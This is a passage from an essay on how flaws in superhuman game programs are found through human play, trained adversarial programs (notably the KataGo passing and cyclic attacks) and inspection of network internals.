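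But the repairs can't explain the whole result. In the 19 nights between the first day and the last, Libratus could have added responses to at most 57 bet sizes, all in the first betting round. The reraising plan failed on the day the players tried it. Unless they had already used the plan's bet size often enough for Libratus to add a response to it, they lost to the original strategy.

Libratus calculated its play in the last two betting rounds afresh for each hand, and the overnight process didn't change how it did this. A mistake there could have survived the whole match. But Libratus also varied its bet sizes at random by up to 8% from hand to hand, which made patterns harder to recognise. Sandholm noticed that the professionals responded by betting more aggressively early in the hand, probably to avoid the later rounds. That concentrated their attacks in the part of the game that the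 overnight process was repairing.

A better test would have kept the first day's version of Libratus and let the same four players return to it with their notes. Card Player reports that Brown, one of the program's builders, estimated that an updated program could in theory beat Libratus by as much as 50 big blinds per hundred hands. That is more than three times the margin by which Libratus beat the professionals. If Brown was right, Libratus still had very large weaknesses after the match, and four of the best players in the world had failed to profit from them.

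### Matches against programs that stayed the same

Pluribus, which plays six-player hold'em, used a fixed strategy with no overnight repairs. Thirteen professionals, including all four who had faced Libratus, played it five at a time for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Brown and Sandholm argue that its fairly steady results suggest the professionals found no weakness to exploit, and Brown said the same in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*.

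The match was too short to show this convincingly. If the standard error over 10,000 hands is 2.5, the standard error of the difference between the first half and the second is about 5, so Pluribus could have lost its entire advantage halfway through without the results clearly showing it. Each professional played only about 3,800 hands on average, compared with 30,000 against Libratus.

In a second experiment, players each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, lost only 0.5 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 1.0, so he may have been breaking even or better. Even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose in a game with more than two players, so Pluribus never had the theoretical protection against losing that Libratus approximated.

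The most recent matches cover a wider range of games:

| Game | Program's opponent | Program's record |
|---|---|---|
| Fog of War chess | The top-ranked player | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| Stratego | Four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |
| Generals.io | The player whom the community considers the best ever | 189 wins, 67 losses |
| Go, with a two-stone start for the human | Shin Jinseo | 1 win, 2 losses |

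Researchers published the first three results in 2025 and 2026. In the three games on even terms, the programs are clearly stronger than the people they played, but some of those people had very little chance to look for weaknesses.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* describes the Fog of War match, held around August 2024, in which each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. At that pace, a 40-move game would last at most nine minutes, and all 20 games would take about three hours. Even with a night to study the first ten games, the human had no time to try many ideas.

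More time might have mattered, because the program, Obscuro, is designed to limit how much it randomises. It chooses among at most three moves, and mixes them only when it calculates that this is safe. It scored 70% against a version of itself without this limit. An opponent with a frozen copy could test whether the limit makes Obscuro predictable enough to exploit, but ten games in one evening are probably too few.

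Niemeijer's single win in three weeks of Stratego is better evidence for the view, because he had more time to think between games. But he earned a bonus for each win, so any game he used to experiment could cost him money.

### Three years of practice with KataGo

Go players had much better access than any of these opponents. David Wu released KataGo as free software in 2019. Anyone with a suitable computer could keep an unchanging copy, play it as often as they liked, set up any position and read its estimate of who was winning. Professionals trained regularly with programs like it. Top players had about three years to expose a program's systematic failures, if free access was enough for them to do so.

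The cyclic attack, in which KataGo misjudges a group of stones that forms a ring, became widely known only in late 2022, when Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. It shows that a program can be far stronger than any human and still have a serious weakness, so one version of the view is false. But this history supports a more modest version, that top players don't come across a very strong program's remaining weaknesses in their ordinary work.

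The main reply is that professionals were using KataGo to improve their own play, and hardly anyone was hunting for absurd positions. When a professional and KataGo disagree about a move, KataGo is usually right, so someone studying for a tournament will try to understand KataGo's move and has little reason to suspect a mistake. This is a sensible way to learn, but it would lead a player to accept a wrong evaluation along with the right ones.

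Players have learned a great deal from programs. Dharna and colleagues cite research showing that human Go players have improved since AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. In the same paper, Brown says that all professional poker players now train with programs. Libratus's opponents learned the idea of betting much more than the pot from the program. Most strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play.

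A professional's normal training rewards skill in positions that come up against other people. The program that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, so a professional who practised its style would get worse at winning tournaments. Players also rarely build a large ring of stones on purpose, so thousands of hours of normal training might never include a serious attempt to test how KataGo handles one.

The calculation for Hassabis's test shows that a lack of reported flaws is weak evidence that none exist. If the initial probability of a flaw was 50%, and players had a 2% chance of finding it in the positions they normally study, hearing nothing from them would lower the probability of a flaw only to about 49.5%. The professionals who played Libratus were actively searching, so their failure should count for more. But they had only 20 days, luck obscured most of what they were trying to measure,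 and the program was different each morning.

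## The view that a trained machine opponent should do the searching

Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack, which Go professionals had missed, by training a second program to beat KataGo. They suggest that such attacks may be an important tool for uncovering hard-to-find flaws. On this view, people should leave the searching to a machine, because it can try far more strategies than any player and doesn't skip moves just for looking foolish.

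A frozen program doesn't change, so a program trained against it can treat it as part of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a program to score better in a fixed environment. Timbers and colleagues point out that, in this case, it aims at a best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against the frozen program. The new program can play absurd moves and lose thousands of games during training, which uses only computing time.

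### How the researchers trained the adversary

The project began with a position that Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, made by hand. He arranged black stones in separate columns beside a large white group. Black can always win by joining the columns, answering whenever White plays between two of them, and then capturing the white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, said the position convinced the team that KataGo had "some major blindspots" (Marcus, *David beats Go-liath*).

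No sensible opponent would let that position arise in a game. The team still needed a player that could start from an empty board, make only legal moves and get KataGo to make mistakes. They chose the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time as the victim and froze it.

KataGo learned from self-play, while the adversary learned by playing against KataGo. The team trained the adversary only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

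The adversary's tree search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary had to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever its search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it queried KataGo's network and picked a reply at random, using the probabilities that the network gave. When it was the adversary's own turn, in a position $x$, the search followed the move $c$ with the highest value of

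$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, \hat{\pi}(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimated result of the positions searched after move $c$, and $\hat{\pi}(c)$ is the probability the adversary's own network gives $c$. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions searched so far from $x$ and from $c$, excluding positions where the game is unfinished and it is KataGo's turn. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

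This change matters most for bad moves. A normal search soon drops a bad move because it assumes the opponent will reply well. The adversary's search can keep the move if KataGo's network tends to answer it badly.

The method treats KataGo as if it moved without searching, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. The team also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns. This predicts KataGo's replies much better, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

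The adversary's network started with random weights. The team's rules didn't allow copying KataGo's weights, and the team also expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy might have just become a stronger Go player. But a random player loses nearly every game to KataGo, so it learns very little from the results. KataGo's training method helped because it also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, which it can learn even from lost games.

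The team also used a curriculum, in which the adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a later version once it was winning more than half its games. These versions were available because KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history. After the adversary reached the final version, the team gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and soon raised the required win rate to 75%.

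### The passing attack

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones could not have escaped capture and remove these "dead" stones before counting the score.

Computers usually skip that discussion. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go, almost every stone left on the board counts as alive. An empty area scores for a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

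The first adversary exploited this difference. It secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was in control. KataGo could have captured the scattered stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game before KataGo had made the much larger area it controlled count, so the adversary won with its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move before passing, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

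This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Search largely stops the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won only 15% of games. A version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search won 88% at that setting, but 8% when KataGo used 16 visits.

The team then changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass while it still had moves to make outside its secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Repeating the training against patched versions of KataGo produced the cyclic attack.

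### The cyclic attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, reviewed a typical game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, where a Go player would normally consider them dead. KataGo surrounded them, and its surrounding stones connected into a ring.

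From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from the outside, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found such a move. KataGo did not play one in time, and losing so many stones at once reversed the result.

In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A player who used these estimates to look for trouble would have seen no sign of it in time.

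David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer about the attack. Information about a point on the board can travel only to neighbouring points at each layer of KataGo's network. A natural way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to pass a running total to the next. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, so a group that is nearly captured looks safe.

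Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the other important features, the misjudgment went away. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play did little to train the network to count in a better way.

The adversary needed a lot of training before its attack worked against search. After 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it regularly beat KataGo without search by capturing large groups, most of which weren't rings, but it won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps it mostly used rings, but KataGo's search could still detect the capture in time. It didn't start setting traps with captures further ahead until close to 500 million steps. If the team had stopped training halfway, they might have concluded that search made KataGo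 safe.

The finished adversary, using 600 visits per move, had these results:

| Opponent | Opponent's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | None | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, original | 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, original | 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo, original | 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |
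| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 142 | 3.5% |

The team estimates that KataGo is stronger than any human once it uses more than about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on an expensive home computer. More search helps KataGo, but slowly. The team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. Given a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

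Training the adversary took just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which is still about 2,200 days of work for one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. An earlier version that took 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million games, fewer than 2% of the number in KataGo's training, but the average game took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much in the later ones.

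The cyclic adversary plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page by FAR AI, a research organisation that worked on the project, reports that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. On the public server KGS, the cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage in these tests because it predicted people's replies as if they were KataGo's, but the results still make it very unlikely that the team had simply trained a stronger Go player.

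Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are two other Go programs that play better than any human. The adversary had never trained against them, and it predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. It won a few games, all with the cyclic attack. Tony Wang pointed out in the explainer's comments that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rank among the world's best 250 players, so a novice-level program could hardly win that often by luck.

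### How Pelrine learned to win

Pelrine studied records of the adversary's games, then played the attack himself, with no computer help during the games. He is ranked 6 dan, which the explainer compares to an international master in chess, well below the top professionals.

| Program | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, based on KataGo | Even games on KGS | 14 wins, 1 loss |
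| JBXKata005 | Program given 3, 5 and 9 extra stones | Won in all cases |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 games |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |

JBXKata005 was the strongest program available on KGS at the time, and its operator had no connection to the researchers. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

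Pelrine even beat KataGo after giving it nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. By comparison, Shin Jinseo needed two extra stones himself to beat KataGo in 2026, after it had undergone years of further training, including on ring positions.

His method was to place a small group where the program would surround it, loosely surround the program's stones in turn, and secure their capture before the program reacted. Throughout, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win him the game.

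Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99.8% for his true chance of winning. The interval for Lee Sedol, who won one of five games against AlphaGo, is much wider. Other people have since beaten KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Fine Art and Sai with the same kind of attack, so it doesn't depend on a talent unique to Pelrine.

### Discovering a flaw and carrying out the exploit

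Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of ability at the other. Lee found a position that AlphaGo misjudged but couldn't produce another, while Pelrine won repeatedly by using a flaw he hadn't found himself.

A player needs ordinary Go skills to carry out the cyclic attack. They have to judge how many moves each side needs for a capture and avoid falling hopelessly behind elsewhere on the board. According to the explainer, most of its readers couldn't do it.

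The strategy was hard to discover because a player who builds a strange shape in the enemy's territory appears to be losing for most of the game, both on the board and in KataGo's estimates. Pelrine knew from the game records that the estimates were wrong, but someone without those records would have had little reason to continue.

Simple hand-written attacks wouldn't have been enough either. The team tried several, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board. The best of them won 45% of its games as White against the original KataGo without search, mostly by getting it to pass too early. None worked well once KataGo searched with even 4 visits.

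The adversary and Pelrine also carried out the attack differently. The adversary relied on predicting KataGo's replies, which is why it did much worse against Leela Zero. Pelrine couldn't query any network, but he understood the general idea and could adapt it. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, while the adversary won 6.1%. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero could search about ten times as much against the adversary as against Pelrine. However, Pelrine also beat it at 100,000 visits.

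People also contributed to the discovery. Dennis's position gave the team a reason to look, and their patch stopped the training from settling on the passing attack. Wu and others already knew that Go programs could misjudge ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues say that they learned of this only after training the adversary, and that nobody had known an opponent could exploit it consistently. The training therefore found a way to cause a rare error reliably.

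Readers of the explainer argued about who deserved the credit. One called it misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo, because they used a strategy that a computer had found at great expense. The explainer's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that if one of them beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, with a prepared move, nobody would say the computer had beaten him.

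Pelrine's wins don't show that he would have found the flaw with access to KataGo but no records of the adversary's games, though they do show that the training produced a strategy a person could understand. If the adversary had relied on exact sequences of moves that worked only against one network, its wins would have proved that KataGo had a flaw but revealed little about it.

### Earlier machine opponents in poker and Go

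Lisý and Bowling had already built a machine opponent of a simpler kind. Their method, local best response, doesn't learn. It starts by treating every two-card hand the program might hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. To decide whether to bet an amount $a$, it calculates

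$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(k+a)\big]$$

$P$ is the number of chips in the pot, $k$ is the number needed to match the program's last bet, $f$ is the probability that the program will fold, and $w$ is the method's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is no bet to match, and the method considers betting 10. If the program would fold 60% of the time and the method would win 20% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth $6 + 0.4 \times (4 - 8) = 4.4$ chips. If the method would win 38% of the time by checking, checking is worth 3.8 chips, so the method bets.

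The formula ignores later betting, so it doesn't account for the benefit of waiting. Against Slumbot, the second-placed program in the 2016 poker competition, the method won 0.76 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start. When the researchers made it wait until the third of the four betting rounds, it won 3.76, almost five times as much. A machine opponent can have blind spots of its own, and here people who knew poker corrected for one with a single instruction.

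The method won slightly more, 4.02 big blinds per hand, when it could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips. Slumbot's strategy almost certainly already covered those bets, so most of its losses probably came from treating different hands as if they were the same.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker formula with a neural network that learns by playing against the frozen program, so their method also works in other games. It won 1.26 big blinds per hand against a reproduction of Slumbot. That is more than local best response won when both methods could bet from the start, but much less than local best response won when it waited to bet.

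In Go, they tested their method on two versions of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move. It won about 20% of its games against one and 40% against the other. They report that the win rate rose to around 90% when they added a curriculum, which started against an AlphaZero with almost no search and increased the search in stages. Wang and colleagues give the results of the same experiment as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 positions per move. The curriculum made a large difference by either account.

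The version of AlphaZero that was harder to exploit won only 23% of its games against the other version. A developer who chose between them by head-to-head results would have picked the more exploitable one.

Nobody had tested this AlphaZero against people. Wang and colleagues estimated that it ranked somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. Their own results include games against KataGo at 10 million visits, a setting at which it is clearly stronger than any human.

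### Disputes over rules, positions and access

The first version of the KataGo paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), reported only the passing attack, which many readers thought was unfair. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* argued that KataGo would have won under the rules people use and that the attack abused technicalities of computer scoring, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed. Pelrine, who later co-authored the 2023 paper, also had doubts, and asked in xutw21's Reddit thread about the paper whether KataGo had ever learned that it needed to capture dead stones before passing.

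Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under scoring rules that its network was given as input and had trained on at least as often as any other set. Wu estimated that these rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10% or 20% if one ignores minor differences. The researchers had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early, as a human would.

This answers the charge of unfairness, but the critics were still right that a mistake about when to stop is little evidence of how well KataGo plays the rest of the game. Reinforcement learning takes whatever win is easiest to find, so a tester may have to block several dull exploits before the training finds an interesting one. The cyclic attack avoids the dispute because it captures stones and would win under human rules too.

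Another commenter in xutw21's thread complained that the researchers had removed KataGo's failsafes and then drawn conclusions about very different systems. Later tests largely support this complaint for the passing attack. The first version of the paper reported that the attack won over 80% of games against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. When the team repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the attack no longer worked once KataGo used 32 visits.

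The cyclic adversary had trained against patched versions of KataGo, so it might have been exploiting the patch. The team checked by playing the adversary against the original program, and the adversary won 97.3% of games. The check was necessary because a different training run did find a flaw in the patch, which forced KataGo to move in some positions where any move loses stones and it should have passed. That run's adversary consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

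Some tests also start from positions that a program would never reach. Wang and colleagues criticize an experiment by Lan and colleagues (2022) for this. The experiment made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board. The altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and an attacker who can choose an opponent's moves has easier ways to win. Dennis's handmade position has a similar limitation, so Wang's team used it only as a clue. Their adversary had to start each game normally and could only place stones or pass.

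Large rings almost never occur in ordinary games, so the flaw probably does KataGo little harm against people who don't know about it. But that rarity doesn't protect KataGo from someone who does know and tries to create one. In all ten lost games that the team examined, the adversary still managed to create a ring or came within one stone of doing so.

A more serious limitation is that the adversary had to query KataGo's network, which is easy only for someone who can run a copy of the program. Timbers and colleagues reply that a tester who can see only a program's moves can train an imitation of it and search with that instead. A poor imitation makes the attack weaker, but any wins against the real program still count.

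This still assumes that the tester can play a very large number of games. A company that keeps its program on its own servers could limit that number, and needn't release the earlier versions that made the curriculum possible. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train on an open program and transfer the attack to a closed one. Their adversary won only a few per cent of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did much better against JBXKata005, a program whose network he had never queried, so the best way to transfer an attack to a closed program may be to teach it to a strong player.

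## The view that the program should be inspected directly

Pelrine beat programs without inside access to them, but only after a machine had played about a million games against KataGo to find the strategy he used. Anyone who downloads KataGo already has everything that determines its moves. Playing against it therefore seems a roundabout way to find weaknesses that must be somewhere in the files. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek argue from their work on a chess network that studying a network's internal calculations can expose its failures and suggest how to correct them.

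People with access to a program's code and weights can examine it in three ways. They can read the code, which people wrote. They can interpret the weights by working out what the numbers inside the network represent and how they lead to a move. Or they can run the program on chosen positions and compare its answers with something they already know. So far, the third method has given the firmest results, although it requires the least understanding of how the network works.

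### What a reader can find in the code

A chess player can read through a hand-written evaluation and look for missing rules. For example, a formula that only counts material puts White about four pawns ahead when White has a king, a bishop and one pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king. But the game is a draw if the bishop can't reach squares of the same colour as the corner where the pawn would become a queen, and Black's king gets to that corner. The formula ignores the colour of the corner, so the player knows without playing a game that it misjudges these endings.

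It is much harder to tell from the code whether an opponent could exploit the gap. The program will enter such an ending only if its search scores that ending above every alternative, which depends on the scores of millions of other positions. The reader can't work this out by reading the code alone and has to run the search.

KataGo's code contained a real example. When playing by Japanese rules, KataGo settles which stones are dead by playing extra moves under special rules. In the forum thread *KataGo rules bug* (2020), David Wu describes a mistake in one of these special rules. In a certain corner position with two kos, White should be able to count Black's stones as dead without using a move. This requires White to lift a ban on retaking a ko, but the rule allowed that only when the retaking move would capture a single stone. The crucial retaking move would capture three, so White had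 to lose a point.

Wu could show all this from the wording of the rule, because the code followed it exactly. He proposed a one-sentence correction and asked others to check that it caused no new problems. One of them replied that going through all the known suspect positions would take a week or two.

People who read a program's code can also miss its flaws. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, attribute KataGo's premature passing to a programmer's oversight that was easy to fix, but the code had been public for about three years when a trained adversary exploited the flaw.

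In a program like KataGo, most of the readable code describes how the network learns and how the search uses its output, but it still supports some predictions about its play. For example, KataGo has hand-written logic for ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, so all its networks get the basic ones right. A contributor to the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* explains that the smaller networks are more likely to mishandle related tactics, for example by playing out a ladder that doesn't work.

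The code also shows how long the search may take to explore a move to which the network gives a low probability. Wang and colleagues explain that KataGo chooses the next move to explore with the same kind of formula as the adversary. The formula adds a bonus to each move's average value. This bonus is proportional to the network's probability for the move and shrinks as the move gets more visits.

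Suppose one move has taken nearly all of the $S$ visits so far, so that its bonus has shrunk to almost nothing. Another move, with probability $p$, has had no visits and looks worse by an amount $g$. Its bonus is about $\alpha p\sqrt{S}$, where $\alpha$ is the constant that sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried moves. The move gets its first visit when this bonus makes up the difference, at roughly

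$$S \approx \left(\frac{g}{\alpha p}\right)^2$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $g = 0.2$, the search first tries a move with a probability of 1% after about 400 visits, and a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, like Lee Sedol's move 78, after about 4 million.

Wu described this effect in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*. In one position with a ring of stones, KataGo found the right move after about 5,000 visits with one network and about 500 with the next. Most of those visits came before the search first tried the move. A reader can therefore learn from the code that KataGo is slow to explore moves to which its network gives a low probability, but not which good moves will wrongly get one, because that depends on the network's weights.

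### What theory rules out

In 1953, Henry Rice published a proof that no single method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others don't. Losing to a ring of stones looks like a property of this kind, so the theorem might seem to make it impossible to find such weaknesses by inspecting the program.

But Rice's theorem is about programs in general, which may accept inputs of any length. Go on a 19-by-19 board has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, and a rule against repeating a position makes every game end. In principle, a computer could work through every game that KataGo could play and determine whether an opponent can beat it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it would take too much computation to be practical.

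Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who wins from a chess position on an $n$ by $n$ board grows exponentially with $n$ in the worst case. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go also takes exponential time, under rules that forbid only the immediate recapture of a ko. These results from complexity theory describe how the time grows with the size of the board, so they don't establish how long it would take to solve either game on a standard board. They do mean that nobody should expect a fast method that works for every position on every board size.

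They also concern perfect play, which is a different problem from beating one particular program. If the program always plays the same move in the same situation, the record of one lost game proves that an opponent can beat it, and anyone can check this by replaying the moves. To prove that no opponent can beat it, an investigator would have to rule out every sequence of moves an opponent might try.

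The network by itself presents a similar difficulty. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a common type of neural network, deciding whether any input produces an output in a given range is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Inspection may therefore find flaws in a full-size Go program, but it is unlikely ever to show that the program has none.

### What researchers have found inside the networks

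A network processes a position in stages called layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. They fitted simple formulas, called probes, to detect each concept from the network's activations. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), they did this for every layer and at many points in training. One concept, the bishop pair (a player still has both bishops), was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

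Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts that people might not have. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), their method compares AlphaZero's activations along strong and weak lines of its search and extracts the features that separate them. Four top grandmasters then studied positions illustrating the new concepts and got better at solving such positions.

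This is good evidence that people can learn something from a network's internals. But the method was designed to find out what AlphaZero has learned, and it relies on AlphaZero's own search to tell strong lines from weak ones. If AlphaZero's evaluations were wrong for a whole class of positions, researchers could mistake the error for a new concept.

The same problem arises in Go. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) measured how much a network's estimate depended on particular combinations of stones and discussed the results with a professional. Some of the results matched what Go players believe and others contradicted it. A contradiction could be a mistake by the network or something professionals haven't understood yet, like AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee. Someone has to analyse the position to find out which.

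*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) points out that a probe also can't show that the network properly uses a concept when it chooses a move. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the move changes. Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The version studied in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and about 109 million weights.

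Leela's network plays well even without tree search, and Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that it looks ahead internally to some extent. In puzzles it solved, they could read from its activations where the player's second move would go. They also found a component that passes this information back to the square of the first move. When they cut that one connection, the network became less likely to find the solution.

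Sandmann's team found that Leela sometimes works out the right move and then discards it. They took the activations after each layer and fed them into the part of the network that chooses the move, skipping the remaining layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the right move but the full network chose another. In 87% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, which the full network usually replaced with a quiet move.

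The researchers concluded that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. To test this, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats influenced its moves less. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The same adjustment also changed the results on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the network solved 519 it had previously got wrong and failed 129 it had previously got right. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The adjustment therefore probably makes the network bolder in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. This supports the view that the network is too cautious in these positions, but it is weaker evidence that caution overrides a solution the network has already found.

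In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in more detail. They replaced its layers with approximations made of simpler parts called features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "one of my own pawns is here". Switching a feature off shows how much a move depends on it.

In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly lower than the probability it gave to a capture by a pawn.

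| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Leave the pawn there but switch off the feature that detects it | 90.6% |

The pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence, and suggest this as a possible source of its blind spots. The table is strong evidence that the pawn feature was responsible. The evidence for their account of what happens next inside the network is weaker, because the changes they made at those steps moved the probabilities by only two to four percentage points. This is a single position, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

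### Whether inspection has predicted an exploitable flaw

None of these studies predicted a flaw that an opponent then exploited. Sandmann's puzzles come closest, because they suggest that an opponent could beat Leela's network by aiming for positions where it needs a sacrifice. But anyone could have found the puzzles it fails by checking its answers, and inspection was needed only to explain the failures. The plan would also help little against Leela with its search switched on. When the researchers tested these puzzles with the search Leela uses in training, it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the right move.

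KataGo's trouble with rings is a better test, since people have exploited it and tried to explain it. According to Wu, the weakness was "first found" in about 2020 or 2021, before Wang's team trained their adversary. He tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo around that time, and they misjudged the same kind of position.

Wu inspected the network mainly by computation. He looked at its predictions of who would own each point, and therefore which groups would survive, and watched how they changed as he edited the position to make or break a ring.

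In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know what the network had learned without examining its internals, and suggested that it was all "guessed interpretation". Wu agreed that his explanation was "not proven". He said a colleague had done a little unpublished work on KataGo's activations, but much of the evidence came from watching how the output changed.

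So at least one person with a copy of the program knew roughly where it went wrong a year or more before anyone built an opponent to exploit it. This is the best evidence for direct inspection in the history of Go programs, but it has two limits. Someone may have first noticed the problem in a game, since large rings turn up in professional play every few years, and Wu's account doesn't rule this out. Also, nobody had yet turned the misjudgment into an attack. Wu says in luigi's thread *Ars Technica article about go* that the adversary was the first program anyone had automated to play for such positions.

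Wu's explanation, based on the network's structure, came even later. He wrote in the discussion *Go has been un-solved* that the problem is intuitive "in retrospect", although that structure had been public since 2019. The structure also can't be the whole explanation, because a later Go program with a different kind of network, in which any point can exchange information with any other in a single step, also lost to the cyclic attack.

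Research on the weights has added little so far. Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's activations layer by layer, comparing ring positions with near-copies that had the ring broken by moving or recolouring a stone or two. They had to know the flaw before they could choose these positions. Haoxing Du, who has studied Leela Zero's network, said in *Go has been un-solved* that a group studying a problem related to counting liberties "didn't get very far". Du still thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

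### Comparing moves with exact solutions

Some checks find mistakes without any theory of how the network works. The simplest is to have the program play itself. Haque and colleagues point out that Black wins some of these games and White wins others. With perfect play the result would always be the same, so the program must be making mistakes, although this check doesn't show where they are.

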